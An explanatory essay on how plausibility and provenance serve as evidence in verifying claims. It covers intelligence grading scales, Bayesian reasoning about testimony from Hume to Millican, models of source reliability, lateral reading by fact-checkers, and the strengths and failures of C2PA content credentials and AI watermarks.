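# Content plausibility and provenance as evidence in AI-assisted verification

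## Two ways to judge a claim

Verification means deciding whether a claim is true. People who verify claims use two kinds of evidence. One is how well the claim's content fits what they already know. The other is the claim's history, including who first made it, how it reached the reader and what happened to it on the way. Journalists and intelligence analysts have long used both. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do some of this work and also use both, often without showing which one led to a given verdict.

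Suppose a regional paper's news desk receives two items on the same dry morning. The first is a river gauge log in which the water level falls by two metres in an hour, which rarely happens. But the desk has the original data file, the instrument's serial number and a signed note from the technician who downloaded the file and emailed it. The second item says the council has postponed the roadworks on Mill Street until spring. Such delays are common, but the item is a forwarded message with no name on it.

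Plausibility is how likely a claim's content seems before anyone looks at who reported it or how it was recorded. The message has plenty of it and the log has very little. Provenance is the documented origin of a claim, text or image and what happened to it since, and here the log is far ahead. It even comes close to having a chain of custody, the strictest form of provenance, which is an unbroken record of who held an item and what they did to it. (Someone would still have to account for the hours between the download and the email.)

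Neither plausibility nor provenance settles a claim alone. Plausibility supplies the prior, which is the probability given to a claim before counting the evidence at hand. A report then shifts that probability according to its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Plausibility is only as reliable as the beliefs behind it, and some of those beliefs are stereotypes about the speaker's group or the group the claim is about.

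### Four questions that run together

In practice, people confuse four questions: whether an item is authentic, whether its source is reliable, whether its content is likely, and whether the claim is true. The river log is authentic if that gauge produced that file on that morning and nobody has altered it since. Source reliability is how often a source reports what is true and refrains from reporting what is false, so the gauge is reliable if it has a long record of showing drops when the river dropped and none when it did not. How likely the content is depends on how often rivers of that size fall so fast. The claim is true if the water went down, whatever any document records.

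Now suppose that a mooring line had snagged the pressure sensor and pulled it two metres up its pole. Every paper in the file would still be genuine and the gauge would still have an excellent record, but the log would be false. A stricter chain of custody would not have helped, because custody only protects a record from tampering after somebody makes it. Conversely, a forger could fake a council letter about Mill Street and happen to give the correct date.

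The same distinction applies to statements by public figures. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes an automated fact-checking system that prefers original sources to news reports about them. One of its examples is a claim that Donald Trump tweeted that the American economy is in a great state, for which the best source is Trump's own account. The account can show that Trump wrote the tweet, but the claim about the economy needs separate evidence.

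A harder case comes from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that researchers use to test fact-checking software. One entry is the claim that the US Surgeon General had previously said that masks do not keep the general public from catching coronavirus. The claim is about what an official said, but the evidence stored with it concerns how well masks work. The stored verdict is "true". Eldifrawi and colleagues retrieved a newer source, which reports that the Surgeon General discouraged the public from buying and wearing masks in early 2020, and that officials later reversed this advice and explained that it had been meant to save scarce masks for health workers. Given this source, three language models labeled the claim "false". The paper treats the case as an example of outdated evidence in the collection, but the new verdict looks like the mistake, because the later change in guidance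 does not affect whether the Surgeon General made the earlier statement.

### The Admiralty code

Military intelligence has a formal method for keeping two of the four questions separate. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed it during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version. The person processing a report rates its source with a letter and its content with a number. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) gives the US Army's labels, which are used below.

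| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

In the Army's system, a report graded C2 comes from a fairly reliable source and is probably true. The letter is based mainly on past experience with the source. The number, which the Army called "accuracy", shows how probable the officer considers the reported fact after weighing it against everything else known. The Army's manual told officers to assign the two independently. Officers could use F or 6 when they could not tell. The system has no separate grade for authenticity.

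The number is close to a measure of plausibility, but it also depends on confirmation. Under NATO's 2003 standard, a report earned a 5 if it contradicted earlier information or clashed markedly with the target's known behaviour, which is a judgment of plausibility. A 1 required confirmation from another source. Confirmation is worth most when the sources are independent, meaning that they gathered their information separately rather than copying one report. Samet pointed out that the scale leaves open how to rate a highly improbable claim when a few sources confirm one another's account of it.

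### Do people keep the two grades apart?

People mostly do not judge the source and the content separately, though it is less clear how much harm this does. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in a 1968 study of an Army field exercise (summarised by Samet) that fewer than half of the reports carried any grades. In 87% of the grades officers assigned, the letter for the source and the number for the content matched in rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and B2 alone made up 74% of the grades.

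Samet then tested 37 Army captains who were finishing a course for intelligence officers. They reread the manual's section on grading before the main tasks and could keep it beside them. One task asked them to imagine that a computer fault had lost the number but kept the letter, and to estimate the chance of each possible number. They also estimated the letter from the number. Ten captains gave every grade the same one-in-six chance, as if the letter carried no information about the number. The other 27 expected the grades to match. For a source graded C, they thought a 3 most likely and gave lower chances to numbers further from 3. When asked whether they could make the two judgments independently, 24 of the 37 said no.

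It is reasonable to expect the letter and number to match. If reliable sources more often report the truth, their reports should earn better numbers on average, even from an officer who never looks at the letter. But if an officer works out the number from the letter, anyone who later reads "A1" will mistake one piece of evidence for two. That makes the 24 captains' answer about their own grading the more worrying result. Miron, Patten and Halpin reported in 1978 that raters may use the source grade as a cue to the content grade, but not the reverse.

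People who read the finished grades, by contrast, seem to give more weight to content than to source. Samet gave the captains 100 pairs of reports predicting attacks on two different camps. In each pair, one report had the better letter, for its source, and the other had the better number, for its content. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time, and 78% when they repeated the task two weeks later. They also assigned a probability to each combination of letter and number. An E1 report, from an unreliable source but confirmed by others, averaged 0.75, while an A5 report, improbable but from a completely reliable source, averaged 0.38. One step down the content scale lowered the probability by about 0.15, and one step down the source scale lowered it by about 0.07. Individual captains differed widely, however, and their probabilities for "fairly reliable" on its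 own ranged from 0.40 to 0.80.

The captains had good reason to give the number more weight, since it is by definition an estimate of truth and a 1 means that other sources confirm the information. Their ratings therefore shouldn't be read as a preference for plausibility over provenance. Later work also finds a smaller imbalance or none. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, found no sign that analysts weighted the two grades unequally when judging accuracy. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) put similar questions to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. The analysts rated E1 information as more likely to be accurate than A5, but showed no such preference in milder conflicts such as A3 against C1, and the public showed none in any pair. When the question asked how trustworthy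 the information was, rather than how accurate, the analysts favoured the better source in every pair.

Conflicting grades may also make people less consistent. Mandel and colleagues found that analysts who judged the same combination twice gave less consistent answers when the letter and number disagreed. Kelly and colleagues suspected that the error measure was responsible, because it tends to give low error for answers near the ends of the scale, where people usually place reports graded A1 or E5. When they reanalysed the data with a measure slightly biased the opposite way, answers were most consistent for moderately mismatched grades. They call the evidence inconclusive. All three experiments gave people ready-made grades, so they are evidence of how people interpret grades, and much weaker evidence of how an officer grades a surprising report when it first comes in.

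### Where AI systems come in

A language model can draw on parametric knowledge, which it absorbed in training and can state without looking anything up, or on retrieval, a search that puts documents into its input when a question arrives. A retrieved page has an address, and often a publisher and a date, that somebody can check. Parametric knowledge blends an enormous number of texts, and in general nobody can trace a particular statement back to the one it came from. If the model names a source from memory, somebody has to verify that too. A verdict that rests on parametric knowledge alone is therefore a judgment of plausibility, however well informed. Three kinds of verification work use these systems, and they differ in how much provenance is available when the decision is made.

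In human fact-checking with AI help, a person gives the verdict. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), which draws on interviews with ten professional fact-checkers from five continents, describes four steps: choosing claims, searching for evidence, assigning a verdict and writing up the result. Fact-checkers consider plausibility when deciding whether a claim is odd enough to be worth their time, and again whenever a piece of evidence looks too good to be true. Their search for evidence is guided by provenance, so they want the original statement, photograph or video, with a date, and links that readers can follow. AI tools can help at any step, but fact-checkers are broadly sceptical of them, and a trial cited in the paper gives some idea why. Journalists who tried a tool for predicting verdicts reported that it classified only 59% of claims accurately, and that 58%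 of the evidence sentences it found were relevant.

Claim verification is the automated task of labelling a claim supported, refuted or undecided, usually from retrieved evidence. The software follows much the same steps as the human checkers. Eldifrawi and colleagues' system splits a claim into small parts, retrieves dated evidence for them, and has a language model label each part. It labels the whole claim false if any part is false, and unverifiable if no part is false but at least one is unverifiable. Provenance matters during retrieval, where many systems are weak. They tend to use ordinary search engines, which rank pages by relevance, and to rely on news articles or Wikipedia. Warren and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 31% of papers that set out to automate fact-checking included any method for retrieving evidence. Plausibility matters during labelling, when the model interprets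 the evidence using its parametric knowledge. That knowledge has more room to determine the label when the evidence is thin.

An LLM judge is a large language model used to grade or verify text, often text written by another model. Developers use LLM judges to score answers in tests and to catch hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as facts. The judge receives a question, an answer and grading instructions, and sometimes a reference answer that it must treat as correct. Without a reference or retrieved documents, it can assess only whether the answer is plausible. With a reference, provenance matters a great deal at an earlier stage, when somebody chooses the source. The judge usually sees only the text, not where it came from. A conversation in DiaHalu, a test set of dialogues, shows how a problem can arise at that earlier stage. One speaker mentions "Dancing on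 the Dream" as a favourite song that Michael Jackson wrote. The test set labelled the conversation factual on the basis of stored evidence that Jackson wrote *Dancing the Dream*. Eldifrawi and colleagues retrieved a fuller account, which described *Dancing the Dream* as a book of poems from 1992, and all three of their models then marked the conversation as a hallucination. The stored evidence was true, but a judge given only that evidence would have needed to know about the book already to catch the error.

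## How prior plausibility and a source's report combine

The Army captains in Samet's experiment had to turn a grade for the source and a grade for the content into a single probability. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, shows how to calculate one. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

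posterior odds = prior odds × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

P stands for probability, and the posterior odds are the odds after taking the report into account. Plausibility sets the prior odds, while provenance affects the fraction, called the likelihood ratio. It mainly affects the denominator, because a documented history rules out some of the ways a report could exist even though the claim is false.

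### A worked example

Suppose the river's level falls by two metres in an hour on one morning in 1,000, so the prior odds of a fall are 1 to 999. When a fall happens, the gauge records it 90% of the time. On one in 10,000 mornings without a fall, a fault makes the gauge record one. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.0001, or 9,000, so a recorded fall raises the odds to about 9 to 1 and the probability from 0.001 to about 0.90.

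Like the gauge, a volunteer watching the river from a bridge reports 90% of real falls, but the volunteer reports a false one on one ordinary morning in 100. The likelihood ratio drops to 90, and a report raises the probability of a real fall to only about 0.08. In a million mornings, 1,000 bring a real fall. The volunteer reports 900 of those, along with 9,990 falls that never happened, so about eleven reports in twelve are false. The volunteer is still right on 99% of mornings, because nearly all mornings are ordinary and the volunteer correctly reports no fall on most of them.

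A report that raises a claim's probability to only 0.08 is still useful, because it makes the fall about 80 times as likely as before. That is a good reason to read the gauge. A missing report is also evidence. If the gauge shows no fall, the probability drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000.

### Copies and independent reports

Suppose that three volunteers on different bridges all report the fall. If their reports are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 90.

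| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| No report yet | 1 | 0.001 |
| The gauge | 9,000 | 0.90 |
| One volunteer | 90 | 0.08 |
| Two independent volunteers | 8,100 | 0.89 |
| Three independent volunteers | 729,000 | 0.999 |
| One volunteer and two copies | 90 | 0.08 |

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, give the condition that makes this multiplication legitimate. Once we know whether the event happened, learning of one report must not change the probability of another. Independent reports can still agree most of the time, since they are about the same river, but they must not share a source of error.

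A copy fails this condition completely. If two of the volunteers forward the first one's message, they would have forwarded it whether or not the river had fallen. Each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 0.08 however many people pass the message on. Partial copying also greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose the second and third volunteers each have an even chance of repeating the first report without looking, and otherwise watch the river for themselves. Three matching reports then raise the probability to about 0.24.

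Independent reports, on the other hand, can overcome almost any prior. Earman shows in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) that the witnesses need not be reliable in the ordinary sense, as long as each is more likely to report the event if it happened than if it did not. If each witness reports a fall on 90% of the mornings with one and on 60% of the mornings without one, eighteen independent witnesses who all report a fall make it more likely than not. Eleven witnesses as good as the volunteers on the bridges are enough for an event with a prior of one in 10²⁰.

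When the arithmetic gives a result like that, the independence assumption is the first thing to doubt. Earman doubts it for accounts of alien abduction, which are numerous and very similar. He takes the similarity as evidence that the witnesses have absorbed the same media stories and television programmes. He would find pieces of a flying saucer more persuasive than hundreds of millions of further witnesses.

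### Hume's argument and Price's lottery

The best-known dispute about improbable reports concerns miracles. David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that we trust witnesses because experience shows that they are usually right. Experience also shows how often each kind of event happens, and the rarer an event is, the more its rarity counts against a report of it. A miracle breaks a law of nature, so uniform experience counts against it. Hume concluded that someone who hears that a dead man has returned to life should ask whether this is more likely than the witness lying or being mistaken, and should "always reject the greater miracle".

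Hume did allow for very strong testimony. If authors in every language agreed that the whole earth had gone dark for eight days in January 1600, he thought philosophers should accept it. But if Queen Elizabeth's physicians, court and parliament all declared that she had come back a month after her burial, he would have concluded somebody had faked her death.

Hume's comparison gives the right answers for the river. The volunteer's rate of false reports, 1 in 100, is higher than the rate of real falls, so the report does not establish the fall. The gauge's record does establish it, because the gauge's rate of false reports is lower than the rate of real falls. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, credits Hume with identifying what psychologists now call the base rate fallacy, the habit of attending to a test result and ignoring how rare the condition is. In Millican's example,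 a condition affects one person in a million and a test for it is right 99.9% of the time, for the healthy and the sick alike, so only one positive result in 1,002 is correct.

Richard Price, who had arranged the publication of Bayes's essay on probability, replied to Hume in *Four Dissertations* (1767) that people accept extremely improbable things on ordinary testimony every day. Before a lottery, the odds against any particular result are enormous, yet readers believe the newspaper that prints it. A reader who followed Hume's rule would have to reject every such report, because newspapers make mistakes far more often than a given ticket wins.

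Millican's modern version of the lottery has 1,000 tickets. A newspaper clerk takes down the winning number by telephone, getting it right 99% of the time and writing another number at random otherwise. The paper prints 718. The prior probability that 718 won was 1 in 1,000, the same as for the fall in the river, and the clerk errs once in 100 times, as the volunteer does on an ordinary morning. But the probability that 718 won is now 0.99, while the probability that the volunteer's report was true was only 0.08.

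### What decides between the two cases

The difference comes from how many wrong reports each source could give. A clerk who makes a mistake could print any of 999 wrong numbers, so the chance of printing 718 in particular by mistake is only about 1 in 100,000. The volunteer's false alarms are all reports of a fall. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the chance of getting this particular report if the claim is false, which can be far smaller than the source's overall error rate.

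Price missed this distinction. He held that an honest witness who is wrong one time in ten would "communicate its own probability" to any event, however unlikely. If someone draws a ball in the dark from a heap of 99 white balls and one black, he gave odds of nine to one that a report of "black" is true. Earman shows with a similar example that this is a mistake. A witness who confuses the colours one time in ten will, on average, call eleven white balls black for every black ball correctly reported, so the probability that a report of "black" is true is 1 in 12.

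Between these extremes, Millican describes a newspaper that reports a daily draw with four possible outcomes, each a hundred times rarer than the one before. The newspaper is right 97% of the time whatever the outcome, and its errors are split evenly among the other three. A report of the most common outcome is almost certainly true. A report of the second is true 49% of the time, a report of the third about 1%, and a report of the rarest less than 0.01%. Hume was therefore right that reports of rarer events are less credible in a case like this, but his rule sets the threshold for belief three times too high, because a false report could have named any of three outcomes.

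Under Millican's corrected version of the rule, testimony can raise an improbable event's probability above one half only if a false report of that very event would be less probable than the event itself. For the river, the break-even rate is exactly one false report in 1,110 ordinary mornings. This is slightly lower than the prior probability of a fall because even a good source misses some real falls.

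A source's motive matters because it can make some false reports more likely than others. Price noticed that people who readily believe that number 1500 came first in a lottery would hesitate to believe the same of number 1, although the two are equally improbable. A person making up a result is more likely to choose the striking one. If a company has a wager on a certain number, a report of that number is also less credible from someone who knows of the wager than from a stranger. If half of the clerk's errors came out as 718, perhaps because a friend held that ticket, the probability that 718 had won would drop from 0.99 to about 0.17.

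Price's argument also shows why anyone who uses a source's accuracy needs to know which cases the figure covers. He imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three when it reports uncommon facts, such as a person reaching a hundred or a woman bearing triplets. If that figure comes from checking those very reports, the next one has a two-in-three chance of being true, and there is no reason to lower it because such facts are rare, since the figure already reflects their rarity. The volunteer on the bridge is right on 99% of all mornings but only 8% of the time when reporting a fall.

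Whether to believe a particular miracle still depends on how often witnesses of a given kind would report such a thing if it had not happened. Earman reads Hume's examples of religious fraud and credulity as a crude attempt to collect data on that rate. The rate depends on which witnesses one counts, because religious enthusiasts in general may often be deceived, while people determined to keep false miracles out of their tradition may seldom be.

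### When the content changes trust in the source

The discussion so far has assumed that each source's reliability is known, but the checker has to estimate it for a stranger or an unfamiliar website. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares two ways to do this. In outcome-based updating, the checker compares a source's past reports with what turned out to be true. In expectation-based updating, the checker judges the source by how well its reports fit what they already believe, which requires no later confirmation.

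The second method is common in everyday life. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) imagine Anna, who believes that vaccination does not cause autism and reads a distant acquaintance's post saying that it does. It seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance less and, if she had thought the acquaintance reliable, to become slightly less sure of her own view. Experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) suggest that the content of a message and the reliability of its source do affect each other in people's judgments.

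Bovens and Hartmann's model makes both changes at once. It assumes that a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, whose answers have nothing to do with the truth. Let h be the prior of the claim, r the initial probability that the source is reliable, and a the chance that a randomizer would assert the claim. After the source asserts it:

likelihood ratio for the claim = [r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a]

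new probability that the source is reliable = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

The second formula raises trust in the source if the claim's prior probability is higher than the probability that a randomizer would assert it, and lowers trust otherwise. Suppose a stranger reports the fall in the river, with r = 0.9 and a = 0.5. The probability of a fall rises from 0.001 to 0.019, while trust in the stranger drops from 0.9 to 0.018.

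That collapse in trust is reasonable if the prior is sound, since a coin-flipper would report a fall on half of all mornings and a reliable observer would do so on one in a thousand. More reports can reverse it. If a second, independent stranger reports the same fall, the probability that the river fell rises to 0.27, and a third independent report raises it to 0.87. Trust in the first stranger then recovers to 0.83, because a real fall is now the most likely explanation. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their trust when sources are independent or share a background, and the results supported the model.

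The philosopher Erik Olsson proposed a more flexible model in 2011. Reliability in this model ranges from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0.5 being no better than chance. The checker spreads belief over the whole range, and the average of that spread is M. Each report multiplies the odds of the claim by M / (1 − M), then shifts the spread towards the reliabilities that best fit the checker's current belief. Olsson's model therefore allows for a source that is sometimes wrong, whereas in Bovens and Hartmann's model a reliable source never errs, so a source that contradicts itself even once cannot be reliable.

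### How a mistaken prior protects itself

Both methods give the wrong result if the checker counts the same prior twice. The simplest way to make this mistake is to lower trust in the stranger to 0.018 because the report is implausible, and then weigh the same report using that lower figure. The probability of a fall then rises only from 0.001 to 0.00104, when it should reach 0.019. The formula for the claim uses the stranger's initial reliability because the prior odds already account for the report's implausibility.

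A less obvious version appears when reports arrive one at a time. Hume and Price both discussed a ruler in a hot country who refused to believe that water turns solid in the cold. Hume thought the refusal justified, and Price blamed it on ignorance. Suppose the ruler gives ice a probability of 1 in 1,000 and starts with an average trust of two thirds in a European traveller. The ruler's belief is spread over possible levels of reliability, as in Merdes and colleagues' simulations. The traveller truthfully describes ice on four separate occasions. The table applies Olsson's formulas in two ways. The first updates belief in ice and trust in the traveller after each report and carries both forward. The second returns to the starting values after each report and weighs all the reports so far together.

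| Reports of ice | Average trust, one at a time | Belief in ice, one at a time | Belief in ice, all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.0020 | 0.0030 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.0013 | 0.0040 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.0007 | 0.0050 |

The first report makes the ruler slightly more inclined to believe in ice, but it also lowers the ruler's estimate of the traveller's reliability to chance, so the second report adds nothing. After that, the ruler regards the traveller as usually wrong and treats each further true report as evidence against ice. By the fourth report, the ruler is more confident that ice does not exist than at the start. The ruler's prior has counted against the claim twice, first directly and then by making the ruler trust the traveller less. When the prior is about a group of people, the same loop can discredit the members of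 the group who are best placed to correct it.

Weighing all the reports together avoids the reversal and makes their order irrelevant. Merdes and colleagues still object that a checker would have to remember every past report and recalculate each time, and that the revised trust would never affect the verdict on the claim, which would depend only on the initial trust. The first objection matters less for a verification system that keeps a log. The second is more serious because the only trust estimate that affects the verdict is then an initial guess about a stranger, and in the table, four reports from one person do little to shift a strong prior.

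Merdes and colleagues also tested the one-at-a-time versions of both models in simulations. Each simulated reasoner received ten reports from one source, whose true reliability ranged from always wrong to always right, and they ran every combination of settings 1,000 times. When the reasoners began with no view on the claim, those who revised their trust ended with beliefs only slightly more accurate than those of a reasoner who kept trust fixed at about two thirds. A consistent liar misled all of the reasoners, because they began by trusting the source and its reports never contradicted one another.

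The team then gave the reasoners the true base rate of the claim as their prior, which is the most favourable case for judging a source by its content. This improved the reliability estimates of Olsson's model, especially for claims that were very rarely or very often true. But for those same claims, when the source was highly reliable, the model's verdicts were less accurate than those of the reasoner that never revised its trust. The model gave the prior so much weight that the reports had almost no effect. Even a correct prior can therefore make verdicts less accurate when the checker uses it repeatedly, and nothing external corrects a mistaken one.

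Checking a source's claims against outcomes can supply that correction. The ruler could have asked the traveller about things that were easy to check, such as when the next ship would arrive, and based trust on whether the answers were right. Reports from other travellers who had never met the first would also have helped.

### Which evidence should dominate

A verifier should compare how often the source would produce this particular report if the claim were false with how often such claims are true. If the first rate is much lower than the second, provenance should dominate, however odd the content. If it is higher, plausibility should dominate until independent evidence arrives. If the two rates are close, or nobody can estimate them, the verifier should abstain and answer "cannot tell". In every case, the verifier should count the prior only once and base trust in the source on claims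 checked by other means.

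## Tracing a claim or an image to its origin

A verifier who wants to know how often a source gives false reports must first identify the source. For a forwarded message or an image on social media, that can be most of the work. Professional fact-checkers follow roughly the steps below. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, went through most of them in January 2026, just after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, when people were sharing an image of soldiers in fatigues leading him away.

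### From the copy to the original

Tracing a claim or an image starts with finding its earliest appearance. For an image, checkers usually use reverse image search, which turns the picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looks for matches in a database. For text, a checker can search for a distinctive phrase in quotation marks, or ask whoever forwarded the message where it came from. The anonymous message about Mill Street might lead back through four phones to a council notice, or to someone who can't remember where they got it. A search finds only the earliest copy that is still online, so a careful checker reports it as the earliest found. PolitiFact traced a video of Venezuelans supposedly celebrating to a TikTok account that had posted other AI-generated clips.

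The next step is to find out who made the image. Tal Hagin, an open-source intelligence analyst, traced the Maduro image to an X user who calls himself an AI art enthusiast and who later announced that he had created it with AI. Such an announcement also needs checking, because people sometimes take credit for other people's viral images.

The checker establishes an item's date and place by comparing it with material of known origin. For example, news photographs of Maduro in custody showed him in a light blue jacket, beside an official who was not wearing fatigues. News agency archives are especially useful because a caption normally gives the photographer, day and place, and the archive may hold other pictures of the same scene.

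Checking for alteration works best after these steps, because they often turn up a better copy. PolitiFact found uncropped versions of the Maduro image and gave them to Gemini, Google's AI model, which detected an invisible watermark that Google's image tools add. Other images from the same week had more obvious signs of AI generation, such as illegible placards and a Venezuelan flag with seven stars instead of eight. Spotting such flaws is a judgment of plausibility, and it will help less as image generators improve.

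Finally, the checker records each step. PolitiFact, for example, ended its article with a dated list of the posts it had examined. With such a list, someone else can repeat the trace and tell whether a search found nothing or was never done.

### Leaving the page

A web page usually names its publisher, but the name may reveal very little about who made the page. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford University students deal with this problem. Participants worked on live websites, could go anywhere online and said aloud what they were thinking. The paper reports three of the six tasks.

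In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to judge two articles about bullying. The American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, published one, and the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, published the other. Another task was about minimumwage.com, which presents itself as the project of a nonpartisan research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both the site and the institute. In the third task, participants had five minutes to find out who paid the legal costs of nine school students who sued California over teachers' job protection. The table gives average scores.

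| Task | Maximum | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the breakaway group's site | 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Judging the Academy's site | 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Finding who runs minimumwage.com, before any hint | 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Finding who paid for the lawsuit | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The fact-checkers left the breakaway group's page after an average of 32 seconds and read about the group elsewhere before returning to its article. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, because the reader opens new browser tabs alongside the first one. All ten fact-checkers rated the Academy the more reliable source. Most of the historians and students also left the page, but they did so more slowly, and few looked into who was behind it. They judged the site mainly by surface features, including the logo, the .org address, the abstract and the references.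 Of the 25 students, 15 chose the breakaway group as the more reliable source.

Wineburg and McGrew compare this mistake to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a type. The page looked like the work of a scientific body. But anyone can add an abstract and references, so a misleading site is about as likely to have them as an honest one. Their likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

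Knowing the source also changed how the fact-checkers read the content. One of them returned to the bullying article after 80 seconds of research elsewhere and stopped at the phrase "no group should be singled out". He recognised it as a common objection to programmes that protect gay pupils or pupils of colour, and said he would have missed this if he had read only the article.

Lateral reading was sometimes slower. In the lawsuit task, students took an average of 1 minute 42 seconds to find a name, while fact-checkers took 2 minutes 8 seconds. The fact-checkers spent longer choosing which search results to open and usually confirmed the answer in a second source. Going to the primary document is good practice only when that document would record the answer. One historian spent nearly three minutes in the original court filing, which does not include the funder's name.

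The groups were small, and the participants had limited time and did not choose the sites. A more important limitation is that the first two tasks scored participants on whether they discovered who was behind a site, not on whether they ended up with accurate beliefs about bullying or wages. The study is therefore good evidence that leaving a page is a quick way to identify its source, but only indirect evidence that doing so leads people to the truth.

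### Signed records

Some photographs and videos come with a record of their own history. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, an industry group. It calls the records Content Credentials, and they work as follows:

1. A camera or program writes a set of statements about the file, such as when it made the picture, with what tool, and whether it used AI.
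2. It computes a hash, a short code that depends on every part of the image. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key. A certificate links the matching public key to the company or organisation responsible.
4. It usually stores the signed record inside the file, so that the record travels with the image.
5. A recipient's checking tool recomputes the hash, tests the signature with the public key, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones.

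Editing software that follows the standard adds a new signed record and keeps the earlier ones, so a file can build up something close to a chain of custody.

A valid record proves that a particular signer vouched for this exact file and that nobody has changed it since. As with the log from the snagged river gauge, this is evidence that the file is authentic, not that its content is true. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust decisions on the signer's identity, so a checker who has never heard of the signer learns little more than that the file is intact.

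The simplest way for the system to fail is to lose the record. Anyone can strip it out, and a website may break it by accident when compressing an image. C2PA addresses this by storing a second copy of the record online and linking it to the picture through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the image. A checking tool can then recover a stripped file's history if the signer set up the link beforehand.

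Far more often, the image never had a provenance record. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for news, counts signed images on the web. Its page *C2PA content credentials* gives 15 among 6,845 images by 1 July 2026, or 0.22%. OpenAI had signed six, the council itself four, Adobe three and Canva two, so none of the signatures came from a camera maker. Two of the 15 failed verification, one because the file had changed after signing and the other because its certificate had expired.

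At that level of use, a missing record is almost no evidence that an image is fake. Even if one genuine image in 450 carried a record and no fake did, a missing record would lower the odds that an image is genuine by only about 0.2%.

### When a camera signs a false image

The most serious failure is a valid signature on a false record. Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. About a week later, the company confirmed a fault and suspended the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack had found a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode that let the camera sign a picture it had not taken. He later used it to obtain a valid signature on an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner.

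Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued for the service. This was the right response, but it also cancelled the credentials on genuine photographs that customers had taken in the meantime. Cameras that already held a certificate could also keep signing photographs until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. The available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, so the pug image still passed unless the user changed a setting. Verification systems that rely on these records should have the revocation check switched on.

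*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) reports another case besides Nikon's, in which a phone camera app with the C2PA programme's highest security rating signed an AI-generated image as an ordinary photograph.

Apple announced a different design in September 2026 with the iPhone 18 Pro. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that the image sensor has its own key and signs the raw data, along with limits on when the picture could have been taken, before the data leaves the hardware. If the owner later asks for a verified version, Apple's servers check the signature, process the image as little as possible and sign the result. Apple also tests whether the data looks like the output of one of its sensors. If a camera's pictures drift too far from the expected output, Apple can revoke all of them.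 Gregory, who has worked on trusted cameras for human rights groups for more than a decade, considers this the most reliable method of capture so far.

A signature at the sensor can't distinguish a street from a screen showing a picture of one. Developers quickly raised this objection, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), and Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper leaves open whether its fraud analysis looks for photographed screens. As of December 2026, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a signing service for photographers that can address this by checking whether the camera was pointing at a three-dimensional subject.

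### Watermarks

Signed records mostly help people show that a picture is genuine, while a watermark such as Google's SynthID helps them show that AI made it. gen-ai.news' *Google’s SynthID AI Detector is Now Freely Available to Everyone* (2026) describes how an AI tool embeds a pattern that people can't perceive in an image as it generates it. A detector later looks for the pattern and reports whether it is present and how confident the system is. The pattern is part of the pixels, or of the sound wave in an audio file, so it remains when the metadata is removed. It is also designed to withstand cropping, compression and changes of colour.

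A positive watermark result is strong evidence that AI generated the file. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, writes that a watermark "almost guarantees" it. The result is weaker evidence that the scene is false, because AI tools also mark pictures they have only edited, so a real photograph with a retouched sky could test positive.

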